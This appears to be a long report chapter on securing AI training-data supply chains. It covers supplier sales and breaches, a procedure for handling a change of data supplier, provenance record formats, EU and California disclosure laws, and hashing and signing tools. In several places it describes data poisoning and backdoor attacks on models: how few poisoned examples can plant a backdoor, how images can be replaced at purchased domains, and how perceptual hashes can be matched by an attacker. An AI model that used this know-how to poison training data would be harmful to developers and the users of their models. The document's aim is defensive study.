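The 23andMe sale involved data rather than software, and the disputes that followed concerned privacy and consent, not altered records. The genetic-testing company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and Judge Brian Walsh described the auction in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). The drug company Regeneron first won with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki to make the purchase, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron didn't bid again. For a few weeks, customers could not have known whether Regeneron or Wojcicki's nonprofit would hold their data.

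23andMe planned to move its assets, including the data, into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The same small group of staff would keep their access, and TTAM would adopt the existing privacy policy. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports that Walsh approved the arrangement, which he considered a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense."

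The agreement also had a fallback in which TTAM would have taken over the reorganised company itself. The data would then have stayed with the same legal entity, so a log of data transfers would not have shown the change, even though a new owner controlled the company and its data. Organisations that want to know when a supplier's ownership epoch ends therefore have to track who owns the company as well as who holds the files.

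About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts within the three months between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing, leaving about 13 million. These deletions were legitimate, but anyone comparing the database before and after the bankruptcy would need records of them to explain the large difference.

Customers also heard about the sale, unlike the users of the WordPress plugins. The company began sending notices to current and former customers on 11 June 2025, and the Utah Attorney General's Office said that account holders should have received direct notice of the change. An ombudsman who advised the court on privacy suggested a stronger measure: the buyer could take control of the data but not use it until each customer agreed. Similarly, a developer could accept a new owner's files but keep them out of training until somebody has checked them.

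The case also gives some idea of how far a failed supplier's promises can be enforced. TTAM was to receive the assets free of earlier claims against 23andMe. In July 2026 Walsh ruled that California couldn't seek damages over a 2023 data breach from the company's successor in bankruptcy, because the reorganisation plan barred them (Stempel (2026), *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*). Another judge refused in September to undo the sale (Atkins (2026), *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge*).

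A group of 43 attorneys general obtained $18 million in a settlement over the 23andMe data breach, which also required the company's new owner to carry out risk analyses and set up an advisory board on data security (Hughes, *23andMe settles multistate data breach lawsuit for $18M*). In October, California agreed to a $6 million settlement over both the breach and the sale, pending court approval (Los Angeles Times, *23andMe to pay $6 million to settle allegations*, 2026). These were government claims about privacy, whereas a company that had bought training data would depend on its own contract. A bankrupt supplier's guarantee that its data is clean may be hard to enforce, especially if the supplier's new owner never repeated it.

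### Scale AI, Mercor and their customers

A supplier's customers may react strongly to a change in ownership even when legal control hardly changes. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the labelling firm Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described the stake as non-voting, so Meta had no formal power to direct the firm.

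Scale tried to reassure the other AI developers it worked for. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised on the firm's behalf that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or customers' confidential information, and that Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily operations. These were the firm's own assurances, although it also pointed to outside security certifications. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive and identified Wang as chairman of the board. An ownership register that listed only voting shares would not show this connection to Meta through Wang.

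Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave after the deal, according to a Reuters report summarised by Verdict. It had spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had budgeted $200 million for 2025. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but the deal may not have been the reason. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company was already winding down the work because it needed more specialised data. OpenAI's chief financial officer had said just after the deal that the company intended to keep working with Scale.

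The customers reportedly worried that Meta might learn about their research. Poisoning would require somebody at Scale to deliberately alter a Meta rival's data, which could hurt the firm if discovered, and nobody appears to have accused Scale of doing so. The customers' departure still affected Scale's business. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that several longtime customers stopped working with Scale, and that in 2026 the firm cut dozens of jobs in the team that supplies data to leading AI developers.

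A developer that leaves one labelling firm has to trust another. By the time OpenAI left Scale, it was relying more on Mercor, which suffered the breach of spring 2026 described earlier. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. Attackers stole a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and published two malicious versions, which collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The article says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Nolan says only that they were removed within hours of discovery.

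The thieves took about four terabytes from Mercor, possibly including details of how its customers select and label data. Neither report mentions altered training data. But an intruder with stolen keys can sometimes change files, and someone who knew a developer's labelling rules could write poisoned examples more likely to pass the developer's checks.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. By July, Mercor had reportedly bought Deeptune, another AI-training startup (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Any developer that used Deeptune's data now has Mercor in its supply chain, even if it would not have chosen Mercor.

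### Withdrawn datasets

When a publisher takes down a dataset, copies of it remain in use. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Publishers had withdrawn two of the collections in 2019 after criticism over privacy: DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance footage from Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces. Researchers continued to use both, partly through datasets that other people had derived from them and still offered for download.

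Withdrawing a dataset can weaken its chain of custody. Anyone who still wants the data has to get it from a third party, perhaps without an official hash to check it against. The third party may have cleaned the data, relabelled it or poisoned it. If the original publisher finds another problem, it may no longer have a page on which to announce it.

The publisher of LAION-5B withdrew the dataset over child sexual abuse material and released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had worked with child-protection organisations to check the dataset against their lists of known material, and removed 2,236 links. Anyone with an old copy or a derivative could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

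That is a small number out of more than five billion, so the new list is almost the same as the old one. People who hold copies of the old list won't get the correction unless they look for it. The reissued dataset is still a list of links, so new owners of the linked domains can change the pictures.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose a company trains a customer-support model on conversations it buys from a supplier, which sends a full new release every quarter. On 10 January the supplier agrees to sell itself to a competitor, and the sale closes on 1 March. The company already has the December release of 120,000 conversations and expects the next one in April.

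The company first freezes the December release by putting it in storage that neither the supplier nor the buyer can alter and saving a hash of each conversation. It treats anything that arrives between January and March as new, because a buyer may gain influence before a sale closes and the old staff may keep working afterward. In the WordPress case, the last changes from the old owners' account came in May 2025, months after the sale. A gradual handover like the one at xz Utils has no clear date, so users may have to go back to a version from before the new maintainer arrived.

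The company has trained on the December release before and knows who supplied it, though freezing that release doesn't show that it is clean. If a problem appears later, the old copy will help establish when it began. Ginder used eight dated backups of one file to narrow the time of the attack on a customer's website to a period of less than seven hours.

When the April release arrives, the company lists every difference from the December one. The April release contains 126,000 conversations, of which 117,500 are identical to the old ones, 1,900 have changed and 6,600 are new. It also leaves out 600 conversations that were in the December release. The company therefore has to check 8,500 new or changed conversations, about 7% of the April release, and the 600 deletions.

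Suppose 20 of the 8,500 are poisoned. That was enough for a backdoor in one of the GPT-3.5-turbo tests by Souly and colleagues, though other training settings needed more. If reviewers read a random 500 conversations from the whole April release, the chance that none of the 20 is among them is

(1 − 500/126,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

If they read 500 from the list of differences instead, the chance falls to

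(1 − 500/8,500)²⁰ ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

This is a large improvement for the same amount of reading, but there is still a high chance of missing every poisoned example. At a minute per conversation, one person could read all 8,500 in about 142 hours, which a company might consider worthwhile after a change of owner. Reviewers may still not recognise a carefully written poisoned example, so they should also look for patterns, such as an unusual phrase that appears in many of the new conversations. They should also ask about the deletions. If the 600 missing conversations include every example of an agent refusing a fraudulent refund, the model could become easier to cheat even if nobody added a bad example.

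The company should keep checking after one clean release. The WordPress buyer waited months before making the first change and eight more before using it. The company should compare each later release with the last one it approved, and also keep the December files to see how small changes add up.

On the day the sale closes, the company should cancel any passwords and access tokens it gave the old supplier and issue new ones to named people at the new owner. It should also ask for a new signing key and confirm it through a contact it already knows. If the buyer kept using the old key, a signature wouldn't show whether a file came from before or after the sale. The old key should remain valid only for checking releases the company received before the handover.

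The company then records the old and new owners, the dates on which they agreed and completed the sale, the last release before the sale and the first one after it, and the person who approved the differences between those releases. If the company later finds poisoned data, it can use these dates to identify which of its models to examine.

Finally, the company renews the supplier's warranties. The new owner should confirm in its own name where the data came from, who can change it, and that it will announce any further sale before handing over control. It should also agree to explain how it checked the old supplier's records, since it has no firsthand knowledge of what happened before March. If the new owner refuses, the company would have a good reason to stay with the December release or find another source, even though the new owner may still be honest.

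Existing standards cover parts of this procedure. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes changing shared credentials when a group's membership changes. Federal agencies must follow it, but most private companies do so only by choice or under contract. ISO/IEC 27001, a voluntary international standard, includes managing changes in suppliers' security practices and services.

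Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier" and make sure suppliers apply such controls, but these controls do little against poisoning. A supplier could therefore hold a respected security certificate and still send the April release without anyone having read the 8,500 new or changed conversations.

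## Written records of where data came from, and the laws that require them

A provenance record documents where data came from, including details such as the date a supplier changed ownership. Developers who offer AI models in the EU or California must now publish parts of such a record, though far less than a security reviewer would want.

### One record, filled in

For the road-sign company's 500,000 photographs, a record kept up to date into year two could look like this:

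| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The photographs as downloaded in year one, with a hash of the list of links and a hash of each photograph |
| Source | A public list of links to photographs on 2,300 websites |
| Collection dates | 3 to 9 March, year one |
| Licence | The list: free for any use. The photographs: open licences for 410,000, no licence found for 90,000 |
| Processing | The team resized the photographs and blurred faces and number plates. It saved the script and settings with the files |
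| Holders of the dataset | The list's compiler until 3 March, year one; the company's data team since then |
| Holders of the websites | A separate file with one row per domain. For the site with 4,000 photographs: a hobbyist until 14 June, year two; a new owner since then |
| Recorded by | The reviewer's name and the date of each entry |

Most of these entries describe something that has already happened, so they stay true. But the file of website owners can go out of date when a website is sold and nobody at the company hears about it, so somebody has to look up the owners again before each new download. That is tedious for 2,300 websites, but the second team would have learned about the sale from this file.

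### What the standard formats have room for

A company could keep this record in a spreadsheet, but a standard format makes it easier to exchange with suppliers and customers, and sometimes lets software check it.

| Format | What it is | Does it record changes of ownership? | What can software check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets (2018) | Written answers to a list of questions | Only if the author mentions them | Nothing |
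| Data and Trust Alliance standards (2024) | Standard fields for data that companies exchange | It names the issuer and the original source, but doesn't date a transfer | Whether the fields are complete |
| Croissant (2024) | A description that lets software find and load the files | It names the creator and publisher, with no history | File hashes, where the publisher supplies them |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile (2024) | An inventory of software parts, with fields for datasets | It has no ownership field, but links between entries can carry dates | File hashes |
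| CycloneDX (datasets since 2023) | A similar inventory | It lists owners and custodians, without dates | File hashes and a signature on the record |
| TAIBOM (2025) | Signed records that connect datasets to a model | No | Hashes, signatures and the connections |

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues modelled datasheets on the documents that come with electronic components. They wanted the questions to make a dataset's creators think, so they didn't intend software to answer them. A datasheet's author can explain a sale in as much detail as they like, but a customer with a thousand datasets would have to read a thousand datasheets to find out about it.

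The industry consortium MLCommons developed Croissant, a format for dataset records. Hugging Face generates these records automatically from what a dataset's page already contains. This makes them common and easy to process, but any mistake on the page ends up in the record too.

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. Sheh and Geappen liken model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended uses, to a nutrition label; a bill of materials is closer to the list of ingredients.

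CycloneDX comes closest to recording ownership, with separate fields for the people who own a dataset, look after its contents and store it. But the fields have no dates, so an update replaces the old owner with the new one, and only someone who had kept both versions would see the change. In SPDX, an author could use a dated link to record a period of ownership, but the standard doesn't define a link for this purpose, so other people's software wouldn't be written to look for it.

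*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted AI bill of materials" that links signed records of the datasets, the training code, the settings and the finished model. If someone alters a dataset after signing, its hash no longer matches, and the links show which models used it. The paper presents this as a way to detect poisoning, but the method can detect only changes made after signing.

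Safronov and colleagues also judge the older formats too harshly. They describe datasets in SPDX as generic files and leave out the dataset profile that SPDX had added the year before. They also say CycloneDX lacks formal signing for datasets, although a CycloneDX record can be signed. Sheh and Geappen say both formats have fields for provenance and integrity.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that TAIBOM relies on honest data suppliers and secure signing keys, and that it has no procedure yet for withdrawing a signed record when a dataset turns out to be poisoned. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the data. If the sample were a random 1% of the dataset's blocks and somebody altered 250 documents, each in a different block, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be about 92%. If all 250 were in the same block, the chance would be 1%.

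### Missing and wrong licences

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, tested how accurate such records are. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers audited 44 popular collections containing more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning. They noted the licence that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub showed for each dataset, then checked the creators' own papers and web pages for the licence the creators had chosen.

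The hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong. The errors often made the terms look more permissive than they were. Even after searching by hand, the team could find no licence for about 30% of the datasets.

This can happen without any dishonesty, when several people repackage a dataset in turn and one of them leaves the licence field blank or copies the licence of the accompanying code. The audit covered only text datasets, and the sites may have improved in the three years since. But a licence is one of the easier things to record, because the creators usually want people to know it. Records of who controlled each source are probably worse, since most formats have no field for that.

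### Why a record is a claim

Even a complete and careful record is only a claim by the person who wrote it. Software can confirm that the road-sign photographs match their hashes and that the record carries the reviewer's signature, but not that the photographs came from the listed websites on the listed dates, or that the hobbyist owned the site at the time.

Checking the source requires evidence from a third party, such as a web archive's copy of the page from the same week. This is practical for a few suspicious sites but not for all 2,300.

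Even unverified records can be very useful after something goes wrong. Sheh and Geappen compare them to batch numbers on food, which let a manufacturer recall only the contaminated products. If the road-sign company learned that the hobbyist's site had served poisoned pictures after June of year two, its records would show which of its models had used them. A signed record also identifies who is accountable if it proves false.

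### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA and its partner agencies recommend keeping these records in a form that is harder to falsify. Their guidance is not legally binding and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

Under this scheme, the supplier signs the original data, and anyone who later changes it signs the new version. A database logs every change in an append-only ledger, so people can add entries but can't rewrite old ones. If a team crops a picture and keeps the result, it stores that version as a new entry and notes the change. The organisation checks the database's certificate before each training run, and stops the training and audits the whole database if the check fails. Publishers of link lists attach a hash to every raw file, and downloaders discard files that don't match their hashes.

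The agencies expect the ledger to help prevent any single party from altering the data unnoticed. It should work well for data already in the database, but a poisoned photograph that arrives in the normal way gets a signature and a ledger entry like any other.

The guidance therefore also recommends checking data for malicious material before accepting it, although it describes filtering as a "best-effort endeavor" for which it cannot prescribe a precise method. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until better trust infrastructure exists. Developers of large language models would struggle to follow that advice because they rely heavily on Common Crawl.

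The guidance also covers data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. The agencies suggest that slow changes are probably drift and abrupt ones are probably an attack. This rule of thumb would miss a dormant backdoor, and it could mislead a customer whose supplier has a new owner willing to tamper with the data slowly.

### What a supplier could truthfully certify

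The agencies want suppliers to certify their data, but their proposed wording varies. They urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". They also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

A supplier that never looked at its data could honestly sign the first certificate, because it would know of nothing compromised. The second requires more, but no curator of billions of web pages could rule out inaccurate material, and a customer could not tell from "to the best of their ability" how hard the curator had tried.

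A certificate is more informative if it describes a particular check. Suppose the supplier of customer-support conversations in the handover example has reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 120,000 conversations in its December release, and they find no poison. If there were 360 poisoned conversations, the chance of missing all of them would be

(1 − 1,000/120,000)³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The supplier could therefore state with 95% confidence that the release contains fewer than about 360 poisoned conversations, provided that its reviewers would recognise one. This limit is too high to rule out a backdoor, which can require as few as 20 poisoned conversations. The reviewers would have to read about 16,700 conversations to lower the limit to 20.

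Suppliers can be more definite about their own actions. They know when they collected the data, who could change the files, which filters they ran, what the filters caught and how the release differs from the last one. The NSA and its partners suggest that curators and model developers attest to their filtering methods and provide test results.

A supplier also knows who owns it, since when, and whether a sale is under way. The certificates in the guidance cover the contents of the data but not the supplier's ownership, so a customer who wants that information has to ask for it separately.

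### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | When it applies | What becomes public | Who checks | Does a new owner of a data source trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | No account of the datasets | The provider, sometimes an outside assessor, and the authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | A summary of the training content | The EU's AI Office | No |
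| California's AB 2013 | Since 1 January 2026 | A summary on 12 topics | Probably the state attorney general, through the courts | No |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Providers of these systems must have data management practices that cover where their data came from, how they collected and prepared it, and what errors and gaps it has. Article 15 also requires them to protect against data poisoning where appropriate. The documentation goes to assessors and authorities, not to the public.

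These rules were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 10.

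The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies it with models, tools, services or components, setting out the information the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The list of supplies doesn't mention datasets, though a labelling firm probably counts as supplying a service. The rule exempts people who publish tools or components under an open licence, and this exemption may also cover many volunteer-run datasets. A provider could use the agreement to demand notice of a sale, but the law doesn't require it to.

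When another company becomes responsible for a high-risk AI system, for example by substantially modifying it, EU law normally requires the first provider to supply technical documentation and explain the system's known limitations. The law has no equivalent rule for a dataset that passes to a new owner.

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training data. This applies even to models released under open licences. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever else the developer publicly distributes the model.

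The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary contains. A developer names the large public datasets it used, describes its web crawlers and when they collected data, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains instead. The developer doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and it names datasets obtained privately from third parties only if they are already publicly known or it chooses to reveal them.

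For a crawl like Common Crawl's August 2026 release, a list of the top 10% of domains would include about 3.3 million. It would leave out nearly 30 million smaller ones, and an attacker could spread a few hundred poisoned documents across them. The European Commission recommends that developers answer when people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, ask about unlisted domains. Someone who discovered a poisoned website might also ask, but developers don't have to answer.

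The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has a field for the summary's version and links to earlier ones, so readers can compare what a developer has disclosed over time. Comparing versions doesn't show whether a listed domain has changed owners, though, so a customer would have to look up each domain to find out.

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the office won't check whether particular content was in the training data, so it could miss errors in a well-presented summary.

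Many summaries are missing or vague. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* shows that it had found 80 by early December. By its preliminary count, another 46 models still lacked one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

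The lab has graded 64 summaries for transparency and usefulness. One summary from the French developer Pleias received an A+ on both, while the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. The grades partly reflect how well a summary helps people enforce their rights, and a high grade doesn't mean a model's data is secure. The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

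**California.** AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially updated them since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics a developer has to cover, including the number of data points, when the developer collected and first used the data, how it cleaned or processed the data, and whether it bought or licensed it.

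The developer must also give the "sources or owners" of the datasets. Of the three rules, only this one mentions a dataset's owner, but a developer can name a source instead. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and uses broad groups such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. These groups don't show which companies control the data or whether any has been sold.

A developer must publish again when it substantially updates a system, for example by retraining or fine-tuning it. If a dataset's owner changes after the model's release, the developer has no new duty until the next such update. The law contains no penalties of its own. It will probably be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, and the state justice department has requested money for this work.

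xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge did ask California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI.

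The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free speech could also threaten other states' AI disclosure laws.

### Keeping sources secret

In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible because a developer that finds an unusually good source loses its advantage once everyone knows about it.

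Bernal accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had relied on generalities about the industry. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. Their example shows that a developer can comply without revealing much, though the public may then learn little. The trade-secret argument is strongest for the exact sites, versions and dates that a security reviewer needs.

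Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that a few large companies control what the public can find out about AI systems. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the California summaries to ingredient labels. (Rashkovich is a lawyer for a group that filed a brief against xAI.) They observe that the public learned of the child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. The example is a good argument for openness, but a summary of the kind California requires wouldn't have let those researchers find the material.

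Secrecy can also make an attack harder, because a full list of sources would show an attacker which lapsed domains or abandoned account names to buy. The list would come too late to affect a model that has finished training, but developers reuse many of the same sources for the next one.

The risk of helping attackers is a weak objection to the summaries that developers publish now, because anyone who wants to poison a language model already knows about Common Crawl, and link lists such as LAION's are public. It is a much better reason to withhold the names of small private suppliers, the dates of future downloads and the names of people who can change the files.

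Developers can still show those details to someone who has agreed to keep them confidential. The AI Act partly provides for this by requiring most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. A company that buys data can ask for similar access in its contract, including the file of website owners and when ownership changed.

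## Hashes, signatures and logs that show whether data has changed

A customer who sees a supplier's confidential records must still trust the supplier's assurance that nobody has since edited the records or the data they describe. Cryptographic tools can replace some of that trust. They build on one another, and each rules out a different false claim.

### From one photograph to a public log

The road-sign company in the earlier example could have kept a hash of each photograph. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If somebody passes off a different file as the one the company reviewed, its hash won't match the one the company kept. The company has to keep its hashes where an attacker can't reach them, because an intruder who can replace a file can usually replace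 a hash stored beside it.

Half a million separate hashes are awkward to publish and compare. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains. The table shows a tree for four photographs, A to D, with two-digit numbers in place of real hashes. Each combined number is the last two digits of 3 times the left number plus 7 times the right number.

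| | Original dataset | After someone alters photograph C |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of A, B, C and D | 17, 42, 58, 91 | 17, 42, 63, 91 |
| A and B combined | 3×17 + 7×42 = 345, so 45 | 45 |
| C and D combined | 3×58 + 7×91 = 811, so 11 | 3×63 + 7×91 = 826, so 26 |
| Root | 3×45 + 7×11 = 212, so 12 | 3×45 + 7×26 = 317, so 17 |

The root changes from 12 to 17, so the company knows something is different. It can find the altered photograph by working down the tree. The left pair still gives 45, so the change must be in C or D.

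The supplier can also use the tree to prove that a photograph belongs to the dataset. Suppose a customer has photograph C and the original root, 12, but none of the other photographs. The supplier sends two hashes, 91 for D and 45 for the pair A and B. The customer computes C's hash, 58, combines it with 91 to get 11, and combines 45 with 11 to get 12. That matches the root, so C was in the dataset. A proof made of two-digit numbers would be easy to fake, but nobody can fake one in practice with SHA-256. The proof needs 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes, for 500,000 photographs, and 33 hashes for five billion.

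If someone adds, removes or changes a record, the dataset no longer matches its root. But anyone can compute a root, so it doesn't show who published the dataset. If the supplier signs the root, that one signature covers every record. Nobody without the key can then pose as the supplier, and the supplier can't easily deny later that it published that version. The NSA and its partners advise recipients to sign a dataset too when they receive it. Their later checks then don't depend on the supplier's key.

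A signer can write any date in a file, so a supplier could create a record in year three and claim to have made it in year one. An independent timestamping service prevents this by adding the current time to the root and signing the two together. The timestamp proves that the root existed by then, but a supplier could still present old data as newly collected.

A supplier could still sign two versions of the same release and send the clean one to an auditor and the poisoned one to a customer. Both signatures would be valid. A public append-only log makes this hard to hide. The supplier publishes every root in the log, and customers refuse any dataset whose root isn't there. An auditor who watches the log would notice a root for a version that the supplier never showed them. The log is usually a Merkle tree itself, so its operator can prove with a few hashes that today's log still contains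 all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so the log's users need to compare what they see.

Browsers already rely on logs of this kind, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to catch website certificates issued to the wrong people. Carlini and colleagues want something similar for datasets, because the hashes they recommended protect users only if the maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list. They also want to log the code of download tools, so that nobody could give selected users a malicious version.

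### Unchanged since when?

These tools can show only that data hasn't changed since somebody hashed or signed it. If a photograph was already poisoned by then, it will still pass these checks.

The date of the hash therefore matters. LAION-400M's maintainers began to publish hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, but many of the linked pictures had changed by then and nobody had kept the original image files, so the hashes presumably come from a later download. If a domain's new owner had replaced a picture before that download, the hash matches the replacement, and the original would fail the check.

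### What strict checking costs

Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of the Conceptual Captions dataset (CC-3M) with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as the original file.

A user who accepted only exact matches would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, mostly because 1.8 million images still loaded but had changed. Most of those changes were probably harmless, since the researchers had earlier searched the same dataset and found no attack.

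A developer could instead use the mismatches to decide which pictures to check. A changed picture is much less worrying on a site that has had the same owner since 2018 than on one that changed hands in 2021. This would let the developer keep many of the 1.8 million pictures. However, registration records miss some changes of owner.

Perceptual hashes summarise how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets the same hash as the original or a very similar one. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this type. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the published one, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that these hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack. Perceptual hashes may also miss a backdoor's trigger, which can be a small mark in the corner of an image, because they are designed to ignore small edits.

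### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

The table shows which datasets had hashes of the images themselves when Carlini and colleagues last revised their paper, in 2024.

| Dataset | Hashes |
|---|---|
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the researchers' warning |
| PubFig and FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes from before the study |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
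| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | None, although all three came out after the first version of the paper |

A version of LAION-5B with hashes was available before the warning, but the hashes covered only the text of each link and caption, so replacing the picture at a link would not have changed its hash.

Published hashes reveal changed data only if the download tool checks files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub have no official download tool, so researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each and found that only one script per dataset checked hashes. The FaceScrub script did this by default, but the PubFig script required users to run a second program after downloading.

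The researchers added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind most of the downloads they had observed. Users have to know about the option and turn it on. The researchers also backed up the hashes on Google's cloud storage for the datasets where they had original or nearly original files. An intruder who changed a maintainer's hashes would then have to change the backup too, or risk someone noticing the difference.

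### Content Credentials

A hash list covers a whole dataset, while Content Credentials attach a signed history to a single media file, such as a photograph or video. The history can record who made the file, what tools they used and how they edited it. It also includes a hash of the content, so if someone edits the file without recording the change, the content no longer matches the hash. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

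The NSA and its partners recommend Content Credentials for tracking where media came from, but they quote a warning that the metadata can't be used to determine whether the content is "true". If a photographer signed a photo of a stop sign that had a backdoor trigger stuck to it, the credentials would still be accurate.

Credentials are easy to remove. Many websites delete metadata when a user uploads a picture, a screenshot doesn't include the original's metadata, and a download tool that saves resized copies usually omits the credentials. The picture still opens normally, and its lack of credentials is hardly suspicious because most legitimate pictures have none either. A developer could accept only files with valid credentials, but at present that would exclude nearly all of the web.

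Some publishers add an invisible watermark to a picture or keep a perceptual fingerprint of it, so that software can look up its missing history in a database. This helps when the history was lost by accident. But a fingerprint that survives resizing has the same weakness as a perceptual hash, and an attacker might be able to attach the good history of someone else's picture to a poisoned one.

C2PA has also extended the format to AI. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how the record for an uncompressed dataset can list the compressed version as an "ingredient", so users can trace one to the other. It adds that signatures help protect finished models against tampering, such as a malicious payload hidden in a layer that barely affects the model's accuracy.

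### Signing whole models and datasets

Sigstore is a free signing service for software developers that several companies have adapted for AI. Signers log in with an existing account instead of looking after a long-lived key. The service issues a certificate for a temporary key and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, which Sigstore built with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Anyone who checks a signature has to state whose it should be, and the check fails if a different account made it.

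The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned the method into a specification. According to OpenSSF, a signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The files can include a model's weights, settings and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two platforms for sharing models, have built in the method.

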